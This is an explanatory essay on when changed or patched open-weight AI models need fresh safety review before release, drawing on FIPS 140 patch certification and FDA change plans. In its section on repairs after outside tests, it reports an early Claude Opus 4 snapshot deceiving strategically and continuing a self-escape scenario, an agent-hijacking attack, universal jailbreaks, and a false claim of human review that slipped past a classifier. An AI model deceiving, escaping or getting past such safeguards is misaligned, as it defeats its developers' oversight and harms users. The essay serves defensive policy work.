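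A developer could exploit the trigger by proposing claims that hardly any change could contradict, such as "the model is acceptably safe". To prevent this, the reviewers should write the claims and attach a test result to each. They would also have to run a broad set of automated tests after any change that could alter the model's answers. The claims would then determine which questions should go to human experts, and the automated tests would give some protection against surprises.

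### Results with and without safeguards

Reviewers need to know how the model performs with and without its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely reported both. They argue that either set of results alone can mislead. Strong refusals may hide a dangerous ability, while a model that complies with every request may be harmless because it knows too little.

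A model's dangerous abilities and the reliability of its refusals together affect how a company can release it. If it has dangerous abilities and reliably refuses to use them, Bowen and colleagues think the company might offer it as a hosted service but should not give outsiders the weights. If it has no dangerous abilities, open release may be safe even when its refusals are weak.

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies need to know whether their safeguards work even if the current model cannot help build a weapon, because later models will be more capable. This answers the objection that a developer needs only one sufficient argument, so such a model's refusals seem irrelevant and testing them wastes time.

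Late changes are another reason to have both sets of results. Suppose a fine-tune makes a model better at virology, and the claim of low capability no longer holds. A company that hosts the model could keep it online by showing that its safeguards still work. A publisher of open weights could not rely on those safeguards, because an attacker can remove them. Reviewers therefore have to compare A and D both without their refusals and in the form the public will download. The EU code already requires comparing a model's risks with its safeguards in place to its risks with its abilities fully drawn out, but the comparison doesn't have to include an earlier checkpoint.

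### Clearing a model with a safety margin

Reviewers could avoid some repeat reviews by clearing only models that score well below the danger threshold. Suppose they consider a score of 60% on some test dangerous, and A scores 45%. They could clear A together with any later version that scores up to 50%. The remaining ten points would allow for measurement error and for attackers who find better ways to use the model. A version of D that scored 48% would stay cleared, but one that scored 52% would need a new review even though it was below 60%.

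The EU code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. If a clearance stated this allowance explicitly, a developer could plan around it. Small changes would need a test but no new decision, as long as the results stayed within the allowance.

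Margins are hard to set because nobody knows exactly how test scores translate into harm. Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and o1 and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75%. They consider two limits, chosen purely for illustration. With a limit of 60%, Claude has a margin of five points and the other two models exceed the limit, while all three are acceptable with a limit of 80%.

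Companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge their safety margins easily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Google DeepMind for referring to a "safety buffer" without describing it. METR urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. This makes the gpt-oss result harder to interpret. The main reference point for Wallace and colleagues was o3, which METR describes as close to the threshold because it had exceeded the expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations. A model slightly weaker than o3 may therefore have had only a narrow margin.

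A wide margin would block useful models that pose no danger, while a narrow one would soon be used up. Leaving the margin unstated doesn't solve this, because whoever decides that an update is "incremental" is also assuming how far the model is from danger, and others cannot check that assumption. If the reviewers fix a margin before they see the new results, at least no one can adjust it to fit them.

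### Three tiers of review

The triggers can be combined if each leads to a different amount of work. The following three-tier system is a proposal, and no AI law or company policy uses it.

| Tier | Typical changes | What has to happen before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | Corrected documentation, or identical weights split into different files | The developer updates the manifest and the evaluator confirms that nothing else has changed |
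| Delta evaluation | Refusal fine-tunes, quantisation, new templates or default settings | The evaluator repeats the automated tests against the cleared checkpoint, and experts re-test the claims that the change could affect |
| Full review | New technical data in a dangerous field, a score outside the margin, or a failed condition of the clearance | The evaluator repeats the whole evaluation |

A delta evaluation re-tests only what a change could have affected. If it shows that the new version is equivalent, or better in a harmless way, the clearance extends to that version. If the results are inconclusive, the developer can pay for more tests or request a full review.

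Tiers are well established elsewhere. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) recommends learning from aviation, where anyone who significantly modifies an aircraft must test the effects and show that the change is compatible with the original design. For AI, it suggests little or no oversight of minor updates and a full re-evaluation after major ones.

Abraham and Bucknall also vary the required response with the type of change. A large shift in capability would require a full re-evaluation, a smaller drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and an edited system prompt or tokenizer would require an entry in a public log. A log entry may be enough for a hosted model because its operator can reverse the edit the next day. Abraham and Bucknall leave open-weight models to future work. For those models, even a template correction should get a delta evaluation, because the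 developer cannot reverse it after publication.

In the June example, the evaluator would compare D with A once and skip separate reviews of B and C. It could start on 12 June, when the company corrects the template. At the AI Security Institute's pace of one to two weeks for automated tests, the company could publish between 19 and 26 June if the results were good, a delay of 4 to 11 days. If D did worse than A, the evaluator could test B and C to find which change was responsible.

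#### Who should assign the tier?

There is a practical case for letting developers decide. They know what they changed and why, and they produce far more checkpoints than any public body could examine. The FDA relies on manufacturers for similar reasons. An outside evaluator might also choose the strictest tier every time, since it would be blamed for a harmful release but lose nothing from a delay.

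The case against letting the developer decide is that its launch date puts pressure on a decision that nobody can undo once the weights are public. A company that has announced a release for 15 June has a strong incentive to treat a change made on 12 June as minor. A company that invites outside criticism can also limit its scope. OpenAI limited METR's review of gpt-oss to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it adopted 9 of the 17 it received. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights.

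As a compromise, the developer could propose a tier, and the evaluator that tested the cleared checkpoint could confirm or raise it within a fixed time, perhaps two working days. American laboratories that test voting systems already have a similar power over changes that a manufacturer calls minor. The evaluator would see the manifest, the training data and the developer's own test results. For record-only changes, software could confirm that the weights, template and settings were identical, so that staff could concentrate on changes that require judgement.

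## How should urgent safety patches be handled?

Even a delta evaluation takes a week or two, and a developer that has just found a dangerous fault may not want to wait. In the June example, the company is a week from its planned release and has a cleared version (A) with weak refusals and a patched version (B) that no outsider has tested.

Under a strict freeze, the company can publish only A unless it restarts the whole evaluation. That pushes it to release a model with a known fault, and gives it a reason not to look for faults after clearance, since finding one would only delay the release.

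If safety patches need no review, the company can publish B immediately, but it can also publish any other change by calling it a patch. Even a patch made in good faith can fail. When Rao and colleagues repaired a misaligned model, it recovered quickly largely because the sound answers were longer than the risky ones.

### Waiting before the first release

An open-weight model has no outside users before its first release, so waiting to re-evaluate a safety patch exposes no user to the fault. Software companies, by contrast, hurry to release patches because people are already using the faulty version.

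OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, days before the planned launch, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). He gave no new date (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights on 5 August (Fortune, 2025), about three weeks late.

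A patch like B is also less urgent than it sounds, because attackers can remove the added refusals by fine-tuning. B mainly protects people who use the model unmodified. If A could seriously help someone build a weapon, B would not fix that, and the reviewers should reconsider the clearance itself.

### Repairs after outside tests

Evaluators have often prompted developers to repair a model, but they have not always tested the repaired version. Apollo Research examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a hosted model that Anthropic released in May 2025. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally.

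In the model's system card, Anthropic says these findings arose largely because the snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily. The company discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. The omission was probably not the only cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the fine-tuning. Anthropic then tested the model in deceptive products, such as a medical app that sells sham treatments. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model's compliance rate had returned to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

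Anthropic had no results from Apollo's own tests for the final model. It inferred from similar scenarios, including some in its automated audits, that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to hire Apollo, receive advice against deployment and then not bring Apollo back for the final version. The criticism seems fair, because Apollo had already built the tests and repeating them would probably have taken much less work than the first round.

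Some of Anthropic's other late fixes only partly worked. In one test, researchers told the model that it had already copied itself out of the company's servers, and it generally carried on with the escape. Anthropic added training against this behaviour very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the released model. The company did not consider this an immediate threat because it trusted its own security to prevent an escape. A developer that publishes the weights cannot rely on its own security in this way.

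OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent much faster. In July 2025, CAISI's testers combined two security flaws with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day, but does not mention a retest by CAISI.

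The same post describes a far more thorough process for OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, the AI Security Institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of GPT-5 in August. The institute filed more than a dozen reports and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

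Anthropic also gave both institutes continuing access to its classifiers, which screen conversations for attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The testers found that a false claim of human review could get harmful text past an early version, and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works for many harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company restructured its safeguards in response, because a patch for that one attack would have left similar attacks open. A rule that rewards the quickest fix could discourage developers from restructuring safeguards in this way.

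In 2026, the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against hacking. OpenAI updated the protections several times, according to the model's system card, but the institute could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error. Other outside testers did attack the final configuration, and it blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks OpenAI had verified from their work. In an open-weight review, comparing manifests would reveal a wrong file before testing started.

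The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6 too, according to a blog post by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further work to uncover similar ones. Blocking the reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that the next attack will fail.

Most of these repairs, other than the one to Claude Opus 4, changed software around the model, such as monitors and classifiers. People who download open weights can run them without that software, so the developer usually has to repair the weights themselves, where side effects are harder to predict.

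### How cryptographic certification treats patches

American and Canadian authorities have dealt with a similar conflict in certifying cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests each module against the FIPS 140 standard. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then issue a certificate for the tested version through their joint validation programme. Many government agencies and their suppliers must use validated modules.

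When a vendor fixes a security hole, the new version has no certificate. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026) confirms that only the original version stays validated. NIST still strongly recommends patching, but it leaves the decision to each organisation because the validation programme lacks both the information and the authority to make it. The vendor should then promptly have a laboratory test the new version.

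The programme has had a fast track for such fixes since May 2018. The security company Thales helped to design it over two years, as described in Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). The fast track covers vulnerabilities with an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known security flaws. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) sets out the current procedure:

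1. The vendor makes only the security changes needed to correct the listed vulnerability, plus unavoidable consequences such as a new version number.
2. The laboratory examines every modification and confirms that there are no others.
3. The laboratory repeats the tests for the requirements the fix affects, along with a set of regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.
4. The programme adds the new version to the existing certificate but does not extend the expiry date.
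5. The programme removes the flawed version from the certificate, unless the vendor shows that users can avoid the problem by following the module's security policy.

Larger security changes go through an ordinary update with the full set of regression tests. The vendor calculates how much of the module it has changed in each of several categories, including security services and self-tests. If the share in any category reaches 30%, the programme treats the module as new.

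The programme also tries not to punish vendors for finding flaws. A vendor still waiting for its first review can submit a vulnerability fix without losing its place in the queue. Under the previous version of the standard, the programme waived its fee for such fixes to encourage patching, according to atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance*.

A fast track is most valuable when the normal queue is long. In July 2026, 285 modules were in active review and 234 were in laboratory testing, according to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP tells companies affected by this backlog to either use the unapproved new module or keep the outdated one, and to record their choice as a risk. NIST keeps vulnerability fixes in a separate queue. An AI regulator would need to do the same, or urgent patches would wait behind routine releases.

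#### What an AI regulator could borrow

NIST's advice to patch first suits agencies already running a faulty module, but not a company with an unreleased model, because the company can protect everyone by keeping the weights private for another week.

The requirement for a CVE entry is more useful because the flaw must appear in a public catalogue, so a vendor cannot get the fast track merely by calling a change a security fix. AI has no equivalent catalogue for faults in behaviour, but a regulator could require the evaluator to reproduce the fault before treating a change as an urgent patch.

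A regulator could also suspend A's clearance once the evaluator confirms a serious fault, as NIST's programme does when it removes a flawed module from its certificate. If the company then published A, it could no longer claim that it had followed the rules. But a company may not report a fault if it expects to lose its clearance. Suspension should therefore apply only to faults that undermine a reason for clearance, and the process for clearing a repaired version has to be quick.

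The second step of NIST's procedure is the hardest to apply to AI models. A laboratory can compare two versions of a program's source code and see that a vendor changed only the faulty function. An evaluator cannot isolate the changes made by a fine-tune in this way. They can check what data the developer used and how the model behaves afterwards, but cannot confirm that the patch did nothing else.

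### Four possible rules

The table compares four rules for B, assuming B is the company's only change and the evaluator starts on 8 June. The dates are based on the AI Security Institute's time estimates for its three rounds of testing, with "several weeks" for the deepest round counted as three or four.

| Rule | Earliest release | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and restart | A on 15 June, or B between 13 July and 3 August | B gets the same scrutiny as A | The company has a reason to publish A and ignore the fault |
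| Delay until a delta evaluation is done | B between 15 and 22 June | The first public version is repaired and re-tested | The evaluator may miss an unexpected side effect |
| Publish A and issue the patch separately | A on 15 June, B up to a week later | The company keeps its launch date | Many users may never switch to B |
| Pre-authorised changes | B on about 15 June | The company knows in advance what B must achieve | The plan works only for faults that someone anticipated |

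Restarting the evaluation makes sense if a patch adds dangerous technical knowledge or if the fault it fixes casts doubt on the original tests. For a small patch to the model's refusals, restarting delays release by at least four weeks to repeat tests whose results the patch probably did not change.

Publishing A, the version reviewers have already cleared, first could be reasonable if its fault is minor, such as refusing too many harmless questions. If A encourages users to harm themselves, publishing it would expose people to a fault the company already knew how to repair. Other developers would also start building products and quantised copies from A. B, the patched version, would still need a test before its own release, so the company would gain at most a week.

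A delta evaluation is therefore the sensible default for a patch before first release. A pre-authorised plan can make the evaluation faster when the developer expects to need a particular kind of repair.

### An illustrative plan for patch B

The table applies the idea of the FDA's predetermined change control plans to refusal patches. The plan and its limits are invented for illustration, and no AI law provides for such a plan. The company and the reviewers would agree on the plan before they cleared A on 1 June.

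| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The patch may only increase refusals in the categories of harmful request that the reviewers tested |
| Data | The company may use up to 5,000 examples from a pool the evaluator has screened, half of them harmless requests with normal answers |
| Method | The company fine-tunes A with one small adapter at agreed settings and merges the adapter into the weights |
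| Tests | The evaluator gives A and B the same 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests, which the company has not seen, and checks unrelated behaviour such as sycophancy |
| Capability check | The evaluator trains the refusals out of both versions and repeats the biology and hacking tests |
| Pass marks | B answers significantly fewer harmful requests, refuses at most two points more of the harmless ones, shows no worse unrelated behaviour beyond agreed margins, and stays within the capability margin set at clearance |
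| Cumulative limit | The company may submit two candidates, and the evaluator compares each one with A |
| Record | The evaluator signs a new manifest for B that refers to A's manifest, and A's clearance ends |
| What voids the plan | The company uses other data or settings, adds another change, fails with both candidates, or learns that a reason for A's clearance was wrong |

The two-point limit needs a confidence interval. Suppose A refuses 80 of the 2,000 harmless requests and B refuses 100. B refuses 45 that A answered, and A refuses 25 that B answered, so the increase is 20 requests, or one percentage point. For paired results like these, the standard error is

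√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, 45 and 25, and n is the number of requests. This gives about 0.42 points. The 90% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points, so B passes.

If the disagreements were 52 and 22 instead, the measured increase would be 1.5 points and the interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.2. B would fail this test even though the measured increase is below the two-point limit, because the true increase could plausibly be above it.

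Allowing only two candidates makes it less likely that a patch passes by luck. If a patch is exactly at the limit, this test will wrongly pass it about 5% of the time. A company that tried ten such patches, each on fresh prompts, would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through, compared with about 10% if it tried two.

Although the FDA leaves testing to manufacturers, the evaluator should run these tests, because nobody could recall B's published weights if the company made a mistake. Preparing the prompts and software before 1 June would save time, and agreeing the pass marks in advance would leave the evaluator less to discuss. The AI Security Institute can run its automated tests in a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting the results.

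The plan would not cover C or D, and it would not have covered the repair of Claude Opus 4, which needed several kinds of changes to the training. If the company also quantised B or corrected B's template, it would need a delta evaluation of the combined version.

Automated tests could also miss a side effect that human experts would find. The AI Security Institute calls it an open question how well its light tests predict the results of deeper ones. Regulators should therefore start with narrow plans and widen them only after comparing automated test results with full evaluations of some patched models.

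### The cost of delay and the cost of an error

Delaying a release for another test is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c × t

Here p is the probability that the patched model has a serious new fault, q is the probability that the test would find it, and L is the damage the fault would cause. The loss from each day of delay is c, and t is the number of days. The formula assumes that the developer would correct any fault the test found.

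Suppose a delay costs $1 million a day and a seven-day test would find half of all serious faults. The test pays for itself if p, the probability of a serious fault, is above 1.4% when a fault would cause $1 billion of damage, or above 70% when it would cause $20 million. The right amount of testing depends heavily on how bad an error could be, so a corrected template for a weak model doesn't justify the same delay as a patch to a model with advanced hacking skills.

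Nobody can estimate p or L precisely for a new model. The formula also compares losses to different people. The developer bears most of the loss from delay, in revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, while the public bears most of the damage from a dangerous release. A developer that decides alone will therefore tend to test too little.

Delay also hurts the public, because researchers and businesses wait longer for a useful model and security teams wait longer for a tool that could help them find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and OpenAI held back gpt-oss for about three, which suggests that large companies can manage a pause of that length. But both companies chose their delays, and a small developer with little money might struggle with one.

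The case for releasing a patch quickly is stronger once a model is public. If the company publishes A and discovers the weak refusals in July, users keep running the faulty version while the patch is tested. The company is then in a position much closer to that of an agency running a flawed cryptographic module. A bad refusal patch would also do less additional damage, since attackers already have A. A regulator could reasonably let the company publish such a patch after a few days of automated tests and finish the evaluation afterwards. The regulator should still hold back a patch trained on new technical data, which could give everyone who downloads it a dangerous ability that A lacks.
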